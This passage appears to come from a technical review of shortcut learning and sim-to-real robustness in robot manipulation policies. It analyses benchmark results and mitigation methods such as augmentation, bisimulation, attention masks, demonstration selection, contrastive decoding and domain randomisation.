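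Results from 2026 also show policies handling new backgrounds and lighting better than new camera views. *DIVA* (2026) describes the benchmark's standard procedure, in which a policy trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each of 10,030 altered scenes once. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 93.3% with new backgrounds, 98.3% with new lighting and 69.7% with new camera views. *ΔWAM* (2026), whose policy also predicts how the world will change, reports 94.1%, 86.8% and 60.9% for the same categories.

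*ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8%, which is hard to reconcile with its category scores. Even if its policy had scored 100% under image noise, its scores in the other six categories would give at most 83.4% overall with the scene counts in *DIVA*. Either *ΔWAM* used a different mix of scenes or one of its figures is wrong. The category scores are more informative here, because the overall score combines changes that should affect the robot's actions with changes that should not.

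### Several changes at once

A robot that leaves its simulator meets new paint, new lighting and a slightly different camera position together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per condition. If $s_{00}$ is success with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ with one of them, and $s_{11}$ with both, their measure of interaction has the same sign as

$$s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}.$$

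A negative value means that the second change eliminates a larger share of successes when the first is already present. For example, if a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally and 80% of the time under either change alone, it would succeed about $0.8\times0.8/0.95\approx67\%$ of the time under both if the proportional losses stayed the same. The values they found were consistently negative, so actual success would be lower than this calculation predicts. Their pairs included changes to the arm's starting pose, which do alter the correct actions, but the pattern suggests that combining the results of single-factor tests can understate the loss at deployment.

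### Policies that ignore too much

A policy can also pass a test of irrelevant changes because it ignores nearly everything. Rewording the instructions in LIBERO lowered the ten policies' success rates by only 25 points on average, but this doesn't show that they understood the instructions. Fei and colleagues then removed the instruction altogether, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried on with the original object.

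Adding unfamiliar objects to the table hardly affected the performance of $\pi_0$, UniVLA and three other policies, but moving the target greatly reduced it. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where targets usually were. This is plausible, though a policy could also recognise the moved object but be unable to reach its new position.

An experiment that changes an irrelevant feature needs to be paired with one that changes a relevant feature. In the warehouse, the second experiment would move a crossing without changing the floor colour and check that the robot brakes in the new place. A robot that drives at the same slow speed everywhere would pass a test that only repaints the floor, and only the second test would show that it does not respond to crossings.

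### OpenVLA, moved lights and moved handles

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* presents two very different kinds of change as examples of the same problem. Moving a patch of light reduced OpenVLA's performance by 36%, and moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32%. OpenVLA had learned from real demonstrations, and the paper's simulated trials took place in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups, so the transfer was from reality to simulation instead of the usual reverse.

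The paper's introduction gives both percentages without the rates before and after. They are probably relative, since elsewhere the paper describes a rise in OpenVLA's average success from 17% to 24% as a 41% improvement. OpenVLA also opened drawers in only 20% of trials in the main SIMPLER tests, so it could not have lost 36 percentage points on that task. A relative drop of 36% from that baseline would be about 7 points. It closed drawers in 41% of trials, so a 36-point loss is possible on that task.

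The light has no bearing on how to operate a drawer, so the result of the lighting test is evidence that the policy relies on an irrelevant feature or is disrupted by an unfamiliar image. But a robot must grasp the handle to open a drawer, so moving the handle can change the correct action, and a drop in performance may mean only that the policy is bad at finding handles.

Changing the brightness is a cleaner test, as long as the objects remain visible. It reduced success by 48% for OpenVLA in simulation and by 75% for $\pi_0$ on a real arm, again probably in relative terms. The $\pi_0$ policy had learned from ten real demonstrations per task, so its result doesn't measure sim-to-real transfer. Adding a few extra objects barely affected OpenVLA, which picked up a drink can in 25% of simulated trials with the original background and 24% with the added objects, but its success fell to 14% with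 many. That drop could mean the policy had learned to prefer other objects, but a crowded image could also make the can harder to find.

### Familiar views in new combinations

None of the tests so far shows whether the policy used the old appearance as a cue or was disrupted by the new one. Xing and colleagues addressed this by recombining elements that the policy had already seen. In LIBERO, they varied the starting position of a single bowl and the camera angle. In one half of the training data, the camera viewed certain bowl positions only from one range of angles. In the other half, it viewed the remaining positions only from another range. The test swapped the ranges, so the policy had seen each position and each range of angles before, but not in that pairing.

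Besides measuring success, they had people watch every trial and judge what the robot was trying to do. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly went for the place that matched the camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. This score separates a robot that goes to the wrong place from one that goes to the right place and drops the bowl, both of which the success rate counts as failures.

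Three policies, including a pretrained $\pi_0$, failed every swapped trial when the two ranges were narrow and far enough apart. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together lowered the shortcut score before it raised the success rate. A policy can therefore stop following the camera angle and still fail at the task, so a success rate of zero does not prove complete reliance on the shortcut. Adding more bowl positions did not help the one policy that received no language instruction.

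More variety could also reduce success. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, success in the swapped trials fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model. These experiments show that the shortcut can arise, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because the experimenters chose the camera ranges around the point where behaviour changed.

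A repeat of the test used a real arm, with a tissue bag and a snack bag both on the table throughout. The training data were 20 real demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, filmed from the left, and 20 of moving the snack bag, filmed from the right. After fine-tuning on these, $\pi_0$ often ignored instructions that conflicted with the camera position and moved the bag that had been filmed from that side in training. Its shortcut score was 0.6, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both sides, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%.

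Each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, so those rates correspond to 4 and 15 successes out of 20. Their 95% intervals, roughly 6–44% and 51–91%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The third object also gave the policy more training data, which may account for some of the rise in success. The extra data less easily explains why the shortcut disappeared, since a generally more skilful policy could still have gone for the wrong bag.

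Another version paired each object with several features at once. The robot learned to move a banana filmed from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon filmed from the right with no cloth. When both fruits were present and the instruction conflicted with the setting, the shortcut score was 0.8. This shows strong reliance on the setting as a whole, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the cloth from that of the camera position. Each training scene also contained only one fruit, so the policy had never needed the instruction to choose between them.

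Large public datasets can produce similar behaviour without anyone arranging it. Xing and colleagues instructed three generalist policies in SIMPLER to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of their real training data. All three consistently tried to pick up a drink can, a task found only in another part. The experiment does not identify which feature of the scene triggered the wrong task.

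### False completion

A robot can carry an empty gripper to a box, open the gripper, and stop as though it had delivered a cup. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, call this *false completion*. They set $d_t=1$ when the policy behaves as if it has finished at time $t$, and $G(I_t)=1$ when the camera images $I_t$ show that it has met the goal. False completion is the combination

$$d_t=1\quad\text{and}\quad G(I_t)=0.$$

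The policies have no output that announces completion, so $d_t$ stands for a lack of significant change in the robot's actions.

Li and colleagues deliberately closed the gripper of a real arm running $\pi_0$ too early, near the cup. The robot's state readings matched a successful grasp, but the cameras showed that the gripper was not holding the cup. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot continued to the goal anyway, and in the other 4 it went back for the cup. When the researchers replaced the state readings with zeros, it continued in 17 trials and went back in 33.

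The shortcut in this experiment therefore lies mainly in the robot's state readings, not in the background. In an ordinary demonstration, a closed gripper beside the cup means the robot is holding the cup, so the readings predict that it will carry the cup next. This resembles the policies in the previous section that learned to repeat their last action, because joint and gripper readings also reveal what the robot has just been doing. The readings are relevant to the task, because zeroing them in normal operation cut success from 70% to 40%.

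Vision may still contribute. The robot continued in 17 trials without any state readings, perhaps because a closed gripper looks much the same whether or not it holds something, or because the cameras had a poor view of the cup. Zeros are an abnormal input, so some of the change in behaviour may have come from disrupting the policy rather than from better use of the images. But the fall from 46 trials to 17 is large, and a test that changed only backgrounds would not have revealed the dependence on state readings.

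In LIBERO-Plus, when the arm started in a new pose, $\pi_0$ fell from 94.2% to 6.6% and OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 4.1%. Dependence on joint readings could explain the drop for $\pi_0$, but not for OpenVLA, which Fei and colleagues describe as relying exclusively on images from the fixed camera. A new starting pose also requires different movements, which the demonstrations may never have included.

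Li and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark of eight tasks. In five, the robot drops the object while carrying it. In two, the target and a similar object swap places, and in one, both the target and the goal move. $\pi_0$ succeeded in 36% of these trials and UniVLA in 18%, compared with 94.2% and 95.2% on standard LIBERO. Giving $\pi_0$ another model's description of the current stage of the task raised its success rate to 59%. These success rates don't measure false completion, because a robot that turns back for a dropped bottle and fails to grasp it gets the same score as one that carries on without it.

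Policies can also fail by continuing to act after they have succeeded. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* scored its simulated trials both at the moment of success and at the end of the allotted time. $\pi_0$ stacked one cube on another in 68.7% of trials, but the stack was still in place at the end in only 49.0%.

### Why a drop in success does not measure confidence

None of these experiments recorded whether the policy's confidence fell along with its success. In the previous section's two-cue example, success fell by 49 percentage points when the background stopped being informative, while average confidence fell by about 3. Another policy could lose the same 49 points of success and have its confidence fall by as much. The two policies would look identical in LIBERO-Plus, but only the second policy's drop in confidence would be a useful warning for a handoff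 rule.

A policy's confidence can also change while its success rate stays the same. Suppose a robot completes 90% of its deliveries on both grey and green floors, but its reported confidence falls from 90% on grey to 50% on green. A benchmark that records only success would not show any dependence on floor colour. But if the robot asked for help whenever its confidence dropped below 70%, it would stop on every green floor, at least partly because of an irrelevant feature.

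Experiments that change only the irrelevant parts of a scene can also detect miscalibration if the experimenter measures the policy's confidence as well as its success rate. After such a change, a well-calibrated policy's average confidence should shift by as much as its success rate. If the two shifted by different amounts, that would show that the new appearance had made the policy overconfident or underconfident.

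A robot's behaviour is a poor substitute for a confidence score. A robot that stops moving beside an empty box may be acting as if it has finished, or its policy may be producing no useful action, and both would count as false completion. A robot that smoothly moves the wrong bag may have assigned that movement a probability of 99% or 51%. Success rates cannot reveal useful caution either, because standard benchmarks count both a safe stop and a broken cup as failures and give the robot no way to ask for help.

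## Training policies to ignore distractors

A developer who discovers that a policy brakes for yellow paint can retrain it or adjust its outputs while it runs, and researchers have tried both. Their methods differ mainly in where they get information about which features are relevant, which determines what each method can fix. The poster in the simulated warehouse predicted nothing, so a method only has to stop the policy from reacting to it. The yellow floor predicted braking perfectly, so if a method learns relevance from the same simulator, the simulator's data provides no evidence that the policy should ignore the floor.

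The main experiments on these methods used either policies trained and tested in simulation or policies trained on real demonstrations. They can show that a method reduces sensitivity to irrelevant features, but they do not measure sim-to-real transfer.

### Altered images with unaltered targets

Image augmentation means changing the training images at random, for example by recolouring them, while keeping the desired output the same. In imitation learning this is simple, because the demonstrator's action remains the correct answer. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed answer. Many of its algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. They train it towards a target that depends on the network's own estimate for the next state:

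$$q_t = r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{\text{tgt}}(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $Q^{\text{tgt}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. If the algorithm also alters the next image at random, the target becomes noisy and training can diverge.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, proposed a remedy called SVEA. The system is old, but its objective makes the logic of augmentation explicit. SVEA alters only the current image and trains on the original alongside the altered copy $s_t^{\text{aug}}$:

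$$\mathcal L=\alpha\left(Q(s_t,a_t)-q_t\right)^2+\beta\left(Q(s_t^{\text{aug}},a_t)-q_t\right)^2,\qquad \alpha=\beta=0.5.$$

Both terms use the same target, which is computed from an unaltered next image. The part of the network that chooses actions trains only on unaltered images, but it benefits indirectly from the augmentation because it shares an image encoder with $Q$.

The method assumes that an alteration doesn't change the value of any action, but the algorithm doesn't check this. If a robot has to sort parcels by the colour of their labels, random recolouring trains it to treat red and green labels alike.

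Hansen and colleagues trained a simulated arm in one fixed scene and tested it in 25 others with new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. The baseline, DrQ, augmented images only with small random shifts. The stronger augmentation, random convolution, changes an image's colours and textures by passing the whole image through a filter with random weights. The table gives success rates in per cent.

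| Method | Reach, training scene | Reach, new scenes | Push, training scene | Push, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59 | 77 | 13 | 12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100 | 89 | 72 | 48 |

Simply adding the augmentation to DrQ ruined its ability to push a cube, even in the training scene. SVEA avoided this problem and nearly doubled success in new scenes, though it still succeeded a third less often there than in the training scene. With a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network, SVEA pushed successfully in 82% of trials in the training scene but only 17% in new ones.

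The type of augmentation also matters. On the five tasks of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, DrQ's average return was 603 with new colours and 578 with video backgrounds. SVEA averaged 895 and 687 when trained with random convolution, and 889 and 848 when trained on images blended with other pictures. Both augmentations prepared the policy for new colours, but blending worked much better for video backgrounds. Augmentation therefore mostly makes a policy robust to changes that resemble the ones its developer anticipated.

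Random convolution might not even stop a policy from relying on the yellow floor at crossings. It applies a single filter to the whole image, so the floor at a crossing would no longer be yellow but would still differ in colour from the floor around it. A policy could learn to brake wherever the floor changes colour. To remove that cue, a developer would have to recolour the floor independently of the crossings, which is easier in a simulator than in a finished image.

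### Bisimulation

Augmentation needs a list of irrelevant changes. *Bisimulation* tries to infer relevance from rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Exact equality is too strict for a robot with continuous sensor readings, so researchers use a distance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give it as

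$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\left[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)|+c\,W_1\!\left(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);d\right)\right],$$

with $0\le c<1$. Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is measured with $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive.

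Take two states that show the same stretch of warehouse, one with a poster on the wall and one without. Suppose that the poster never appears or disappears, that every action leaves the robot in the state it started from, and that each action earns the same reward in both states. Then

$$d=(1-c)\times0+c\,d,$$

and since $c<1$, the only solution is $d=0$. The poster is irrelevant. Now replace it with a stop sign, so that braking earns 1 where the sign hangs and 0 where it does not, while the other actions still earn equal rewards. The equation becomes $d=(1-c)+c\,d$, which gives $d=1$. Differences that matter only later also count. If two states earn equal rewards now but lead with certainty to states a distance of 1 apart, their own distance is $c$, or 0.9 when $c=0.9$.

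Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder so that distances between representations $z_i$ and $z_j$ matched this metric. They replaced the maximum over actions with the actions the current policy actually took, and used a learned model $\hat P$ to predict the next representation:

$$J=\left(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2\!\left(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\right)\right)^2.$$

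$W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to calculate for the Gaussian predictions of $\hat P$. In tests on simulated control tasks with natural videos in the background and on highway driving with changing clouds and weather, the method was substantially more robust to distractors than baselines that learned to reconstruct images or to match related views.

Later work casts doubt on how much of such gains comes from the metric. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of this type with simpler baselines in 370 simulated task configurations. They measured both the return and how well each encoder filtered out distractions. Plain soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no bisimulation loss, was a surprisingly strong baseline. One of the five methods, SimSR, did best when the observations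 were numerical state readings with added noise, but much of its success came from normalising the features and predicting its own next representation. The metric loss had only a marginal benefit when it alone was used to train the encoder. Greyscale video backgrounds, a common distraction in earlier papers, added little difficulty.

Even an exact bisimulation metric would not remove floor colour from the representation. Bisimulation removes features that do not help to predict reward, and in this simulator floor colour predicts reward perfectly. Yellow crossings and grey corridors must be far apart under the metric because braking earns different rewards in them, and an encoder can separate them by floor colour. The simulator contains no grey crossings, so the metric never compares a yellow crossing with a grey one.

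The reward can also contain too little information. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that rewards in many real tasks are mostly zero or nearly constant. If every observed reward is the same, $d=0$ for all pairs of states solves the bisimulation equation, and the loss pushes the encoder to give every state the same representation. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) instead uses controllability, keeping features that are relevant to what the robot's actions can change. This works without reward but can omit features the task requires. For example, a traffic light does not respond to the robot or alter how the robot moves, so a representation built only from controllability need not retain it.

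### World models that leave out the background

A world model predicts what will happen next, which lets a robot plan or learn from imagined experience. If the model has to reconstruct the whole camera image, it must represent moving clouds and passing cars even when they don't affect the task. A model can instead separate relevant from irrelevant content and predict only what is relevant.

Luo and colleagues use a formal setting for this, the exogenous block Markov decision process. The hidden state has a relevant part $s$ and an irrelevant part $\xi$, and

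$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi),$$

while the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$. A television on the warehouse wall belongs to $\xi$, because its picture changes independently of the robot and has no effect on what the robot should do.

DeepMDP, one of the baselines in their study, approximates the relevant part without reconstructing images in their implementation. Its encoder $\phi$ turns an observation $x$ into a representation, and two additional losses train the encoder together with the usual reinforcement learning loss:

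$$J_{\text{reward}}=\left(\hat R(\phi(x),a)-r\right)^2,\qquad J_{\text{next}}=-\log\hat P\left(\phi(x')\mid\phi(x),a\right).$$

The first measures how badly the representation predicts the reward, and the second measures how badly it predicts the next representation. The second would be useless alone, because the encoder could minimize it by giving every observation the same representation. Predicting the reward forces the encoder to keep some information about the task.

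DeepMDP was another unexpectedly strong baseline, which suggests that simple prediction losses achieve much of what the more elaborate metrics were meant to do. But an encoder with low losses may still retain the background. A poster that never moves is easy to predict, so retaining it barely increases the loss.

### Masks from human labels

A person can tell that the floor colour in the simulated warehouse is irrelevant. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use such judgements as a training signal in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. Annotators click on the relevant objects in the first frame of a video, and software tracks them through the rest. A small network then learns to use the camera image and the instruction to predict a mask $M$, with values near 1 for the robot and the objects it needs and near 0 elsewhere.

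The mask is used only when fine-tuning the robot's policy. For each patch of the image, the method compares the share of the policy's attention that the patch receives with its share of the mask. If $\bar a$ is the vector of attention values and $w$ the mask averaged over the same patches, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AFP}}=\left\lVert\frac{\bar a}{\sum_i\bar a_i}-\frac{w}{\sum_i w_i}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

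Suppose an image has four patches and the mask marks two, so the target is $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$. A policy that attends equally to all four patches has a loss of 0.25, while one that attends to a single relevant patch has a loss of 0.5, even though it ignores the background. The loss penalises uneven attention within the mask, which could be a disadvantage when one small part, such as a handle, matters most.

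The loss can also conflict with learning the right actions. When its gradient points against that of the action loss, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting component. The gradients conflicted in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps (56%), and training became unstable without the correction. Two unrelated gradients would point against each other about half the time, so this rate alone does not indicate serious conflict.

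They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. In simulation, they used eight tasks with 500 generated demonstrations each, and added three to five unrelated objects to the tabletop for testing. On a real arm, they used five tasks with 300 real demonstrations each, and the changes for testing included spare furniture parts and unfamiliar socks. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$.

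| Test | Familiar scenes, ordinary | Familiar scenes, with masks | Added distractors, ordinary | Added distractors, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks | 83 | 88 | 41 | 71 |
| Five real tasks | 60 | 69 | 27 | 53 |

Three other models gained between 23 and 30 points in the cluttered simulated scenes. In real scenes with distractors, the masks raised successes from 40 to 80 in 150 trials, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. The gain in familiar real scenes, from 90 successes to 103, could be due to chance. Since the masks helped far more when there were distractors, they probably worked mainly by reducing distraction rather than by making the policy more skilful.

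The attention measurements are less convincing. Sun and colleagues scored the overlap between the policy's attention and human-labelled masks from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning of $\pi_{0.5}$, the overlap was 0.170 in familiar simulated scenes, where the policy succeeded 83% of the time, and 0.159 in cluttered ones, where its success rate fell by half. Poor overlap therefore can't explain the failures by itself. Training with the masks raised the overlap above 0.9, but the training loss rewards almost exactly that. The added objects were also new to the policy, so the test measures resistance to unfamiliar clutter more directly than reliance on a correlation in the training data.

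A mask could still correct the yellow-floor policy even if the training data had no grey crossings, because the labels come from outside the simulator. But an annotator who thought the yellow paint indicated a crossing would include it in the mask and strengthen the shortcut.

### Choosing demonstrations by their effect on failure

*CUPID* runs the trained policy, records which trials succeed, and estimates which demonstrations made the actions in the failed trials more likely. This requires no labels for objects or backgrounds.

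The estimate uses an *influence function*, which approximates how a trained model would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. For a demonstrated step $(s,a)$ and a trial step $(s',a')$, the influence is

$$I=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss on the demonstrated step, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A positive value means that giving the demonstrated step more weight would make the trial action more likely. Each trial $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success and $-1$ for failure. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ over $m$ trials of length $T$ is

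$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac1m\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}I.$$

If a demonstration has a total influence of 2 on the actions in a failed trial and 0.5 on those in a successful one, it scores $(-2+0.5)/2=-0.75$, ignoring trial length. Removing the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retraining should improve the policy.

In the bookshelf experiment, where a white background tended to accompany the horizontal pull, reselecting the demonstrations in this way raised success from 44% (11 of 25 trials) to 84% (21 of 25). A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. DemInf, a baseline that favours diverse and predictable demonstrations, gave a negligible gain because it favoured the more uniform horizontal pulls. Adding a similar quality measure to *CUPID* caused the same problem.

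The method worked here because the data also included the opposite pairings of background and motion, so removing demonstrations could restore the balance. In the warehouse example, no simulated frame shows a grey crossing, so selecting among them would not help. The method also needs trials that expose the problem, and a policy that follows the yellow floor never fails in its simulator, so there would be no failures to trace. A developer could run trials in the real building and use those failures to select simulated demonstrations, but *CUPID* tested only policies trained and evaluated in the same medium.

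Failures can also reveal problems other than visual shortcuts. In another real-world experiment, a robot had to put a recycling bin under a receptacle by either sliding it or picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. The experimenters then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but left the bin looking the same. The original policy failed every trial. After *CUPID* favoured demonstrations of lifting, success reached 84–88%. Masks and image augmentation could not have identified this problem because it was not visible.

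Scoring a whole dataset this way takes about as much computation as training the policy, and more complex tasks may need 50 to 100 trials for a stable ranking. The approach also scores each demonstration separately, although a demonstration's value can depend on which others remain. In one simulated task, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse.

### Correcting actions at run time

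Retraining a large policy is expensive, and its weights may not be available. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* leaves the policy alone and changes how the robot chooses among its actions. At each step, software finds the target object, removes it from the camera image and fills the hole with plausible background. The policy then processes both the original image $o$ and the edited image $\hat o$. The robot samples its action from

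$$\pi^*(a\mid o)=\frac1C\,\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid\hat o)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action that remains likely after the object has gone probably owes its high score to the background, so the formula lowers its probability relative to actions that depend on the object. Setting $\alpha=0$ restores the original policy. Some policies generate actions without reporting their probabilities, and for these the method draws 24 actions and estimates a distribution from them.

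In the earlier two-cue example, the relevant cue gave odds of 9 to 1 and the background 99 to 1. When they disagree, the policy favours the background's action by 99 to 9, or 11 to 1. If removing the object removes only the relevant cue, the odds on the edited image are 99 to 1. With $\alpha=1$, the formula divides the odds of 11 by 9, leaving 1.2 to 1 in favour of the background, so the robot would follow the background about 55% of the time instead of 92%. The relevant cue's action would become more likely than the background's only with $\alpha$ above 1.09, and the paper tested values from 0 to 1.

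When the cues agree, the formula also makes the policy more overconfident. Setting $\alpha=1$ raises the odds from 891:1 to 8,019:1, and confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, although the decision at deployment is still right only 90% of the time. The ratio $\pi(a\mid o)/\pi(a\mid\hat o)$ alone would give the correct odds of 9:1, because the background cancels out. In practice the ratio may be unreliable, since a real policy has seldom seen images with an object erased. If the policy ignores the object entirely, it produces the same distribution for both images and the correction does nothing.

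The baselines were the same policies without the correction. In nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials each and automatic object detection, average success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for $\pi_0$. These are relative gains of 50.6%, 29.7% and 8.9%. However, Octo's success at closing drawers fell from 31% to 21%. All three policies had learned mostly from real demonstrations.

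On a real arm, the correction increased $\pi_0$'s average success rate across six tasks by 108% in relative terms, but the robot took 24% longer. The baseline was weak because $\pi_0$ had only ten fine-tuning demonstrations per task. In cube stacking, successes rose from one in 20 trials to two.

### Learning to ignore a feature that matters

All of these methods can suppress a feature that the policy needs in the real world. Suppose the warehouse simulator includes shiny floors for visual variety, but shine has no effect on friction. Augmentation trains the policy to give shiny and dull floors the same value. Bisimulation puts them at distance zero because they lead to the same rewards in the simulator. In the real warehouse, some shiny floors are wet and the robot needs more room to stop on them, but the policy has learned to ignore shine, which would help it detect them.

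If the encoder maps wet and dry floors to the same representation, no later layer can separate them. Suppose the robot stops in time on 99% of dry approaches and 40% of wet ones, and 5% of approaches are wet. A confidence score computed from that representation can at best match the overall success rate of 96% on every approach. It cannot trigger a handoff specifically on wet floors, however much data the developer uses to calibrate it.

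Keeping the feature also has a drawback, because shine can cause false alarms. Suppose another 15% of approaches are over floors that are shiny but dry. A robot that stops to request help whenever it detects shine would then stop on 20% of approaches, and three quarters of those stops would be unnecessary. Training the robot to ignore shine removes both the false alarms and the true ones.

The published gains come from tests that alter only features the policy should ignore, so they do not measure this risk. Hansen and colleagues define their target environments as having the same dynamics and rewards as the training environment. Luo and colleagues assume that the irrelevant part of the state never affects the reward. The first condition fails when simulated and real physics differ. The second can appear true in a simulator that omits a hazard, yet be false in the real world.

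Human judgement is fallible in a similar way. In one of Sun and colleagues' real-world tasks, the robot puts a garment in a cabinet and closes the door. The cabinet's right-hand door was always shut during training but was left open as a distractor in the test. With masks, success in that test rose from 7 to 16 trials out of 30, so treating the open door as irrelevant helped. In another cabinet, an open door might block the arm or need closing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when relevance is ambiguous or a scene differs from those the annotators labelled.

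Run-time correction defines relevance more narrowly, because it removes only the target object from the edited image. If someone's hand is between the gripper and a drink can, the hand appears in both the original and edited images, so the formula amplifies the evidence for reaching towards the can but not the evidence for avoiding the hand. This could make even a policy that had learned to stop for hands more likely to keep going.

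Selecting demonstrations based on observed failures lets the developer avoid deciding in advance what matters, but it accounts only for failures that occur during trials. If a hazard appears in 2% of trials, a set of 25 trials will miss it about 60% of the time. The developer may then remove the demonstrations that would have prepared the robot for that hazard because they look redundant.

Some of these mistakes are easier to undo than others. A developer can switch off run-time correction, or restore deleted demonstrations and retrain. A policy trained with attention masks still receives the full image, so it may retain some information from outside the mask. An encoder that has merged wet and dry floors is harder to fix. To check for this before deployment, a developer can make the simulated wet floors slippery, freeze the encoder and train a new controller on top of it. If the controller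 cannot learn to slow down on wet floors, but one trained with a fresh encoder can, the old encoder has probably discarded information the robot needs.

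## Domain randomisation and its record on real robots

Domain randomisation changes the training scenes, whereas most of the methods in the previous section take them as given. Zhao and colleagues described it in 2020 as the most widely used method for moving a policy from simulation to a real robot.

### How randomisation breaks a shortcut

Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's settings, such as floor colours, lamp positions, friction and the weight of the load. The developer chooses a distribution $p(\xi)$, often just a range for each setting. Each round of training draws a new $\xi$, collects experience in a simulator with those settings, and updates the policy. Over many rounds, this maximises the average return over the draws:

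$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under settings $\xi$. In imitation learning, training minimises the average prediction error instead.

The simulator doesn't have to look like the real world on average. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, give the aim as

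$$\operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{real}})\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{DR}}),$$

which means that some randomised simulator could have produced any observation the robot will meet. This is a demanding condition. A renderer that never blurs an image can't satisfy it, however many wall colours it draws.

If the simulator draws floor colour independently of where the crossings are, yellow is equally likely at a crossing and elsewhere. In Bayes' rule,

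$$\frac{P(\text{crossing}\mid\text{yellow})}{P(\text{no crossing}\mid\text{yellow})}=\frac{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{crossing})}{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{no crossing})}\times\frac{P(\text{crossing})}{P(\text{no crossing})},$$

the first factor on the right is then 1, so seeing yellow tells the policy nothing about whether to brake. A policy that brakes for yellow now earns less than one that brakes for crossings.

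Domain randomisation works only for the factors that the developer randomises. The earlier robot chooses between two actions using a relevant cue that is right 90% of the time and a floor colour that is right 99% of the time in simulation. Suppose there is also a wall sign that is right 95% of the time in simulation, and the three cues err independently. An optimal learner then takes whichever action at least two of the cues indicate. If the colour and the sign are each right only half the time at deployment, its accuracy falls to $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=70\%$.

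Suppose the developer randomises only the floor colour. The learner then ignores the floor and follows the sign whenever the sign and the relevant cue conflict, because the odds are 19 to 1 for the sign and 9 to 1 for the relevant cue. Its accuracy at deployment falls to 50%. Randomising the sign as well would raise accuracy to 90%. Removing only one of two shortcuts can therefore lower a robot's accuracy, because the policy comes to depend entirely on the other.

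### From drones to a Rubik's cube

The best-known successes date from 2016 to 2019. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a network to predict collisions from single camera images, using only rendered images of corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. The network then steered a real drone through indoor spaces.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained an object detector rather than a control policy. The detector learned to locate simple shapes on a table from rendered scenes with deliberately unrealistic textures, and its average error on real images was about 1.5 cm. A robot using the detector and a conventional motion planner picked the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 trials. Including distractor objects in the training scenes was critical for handling real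 distractors, but adding noise to the images made little difference.

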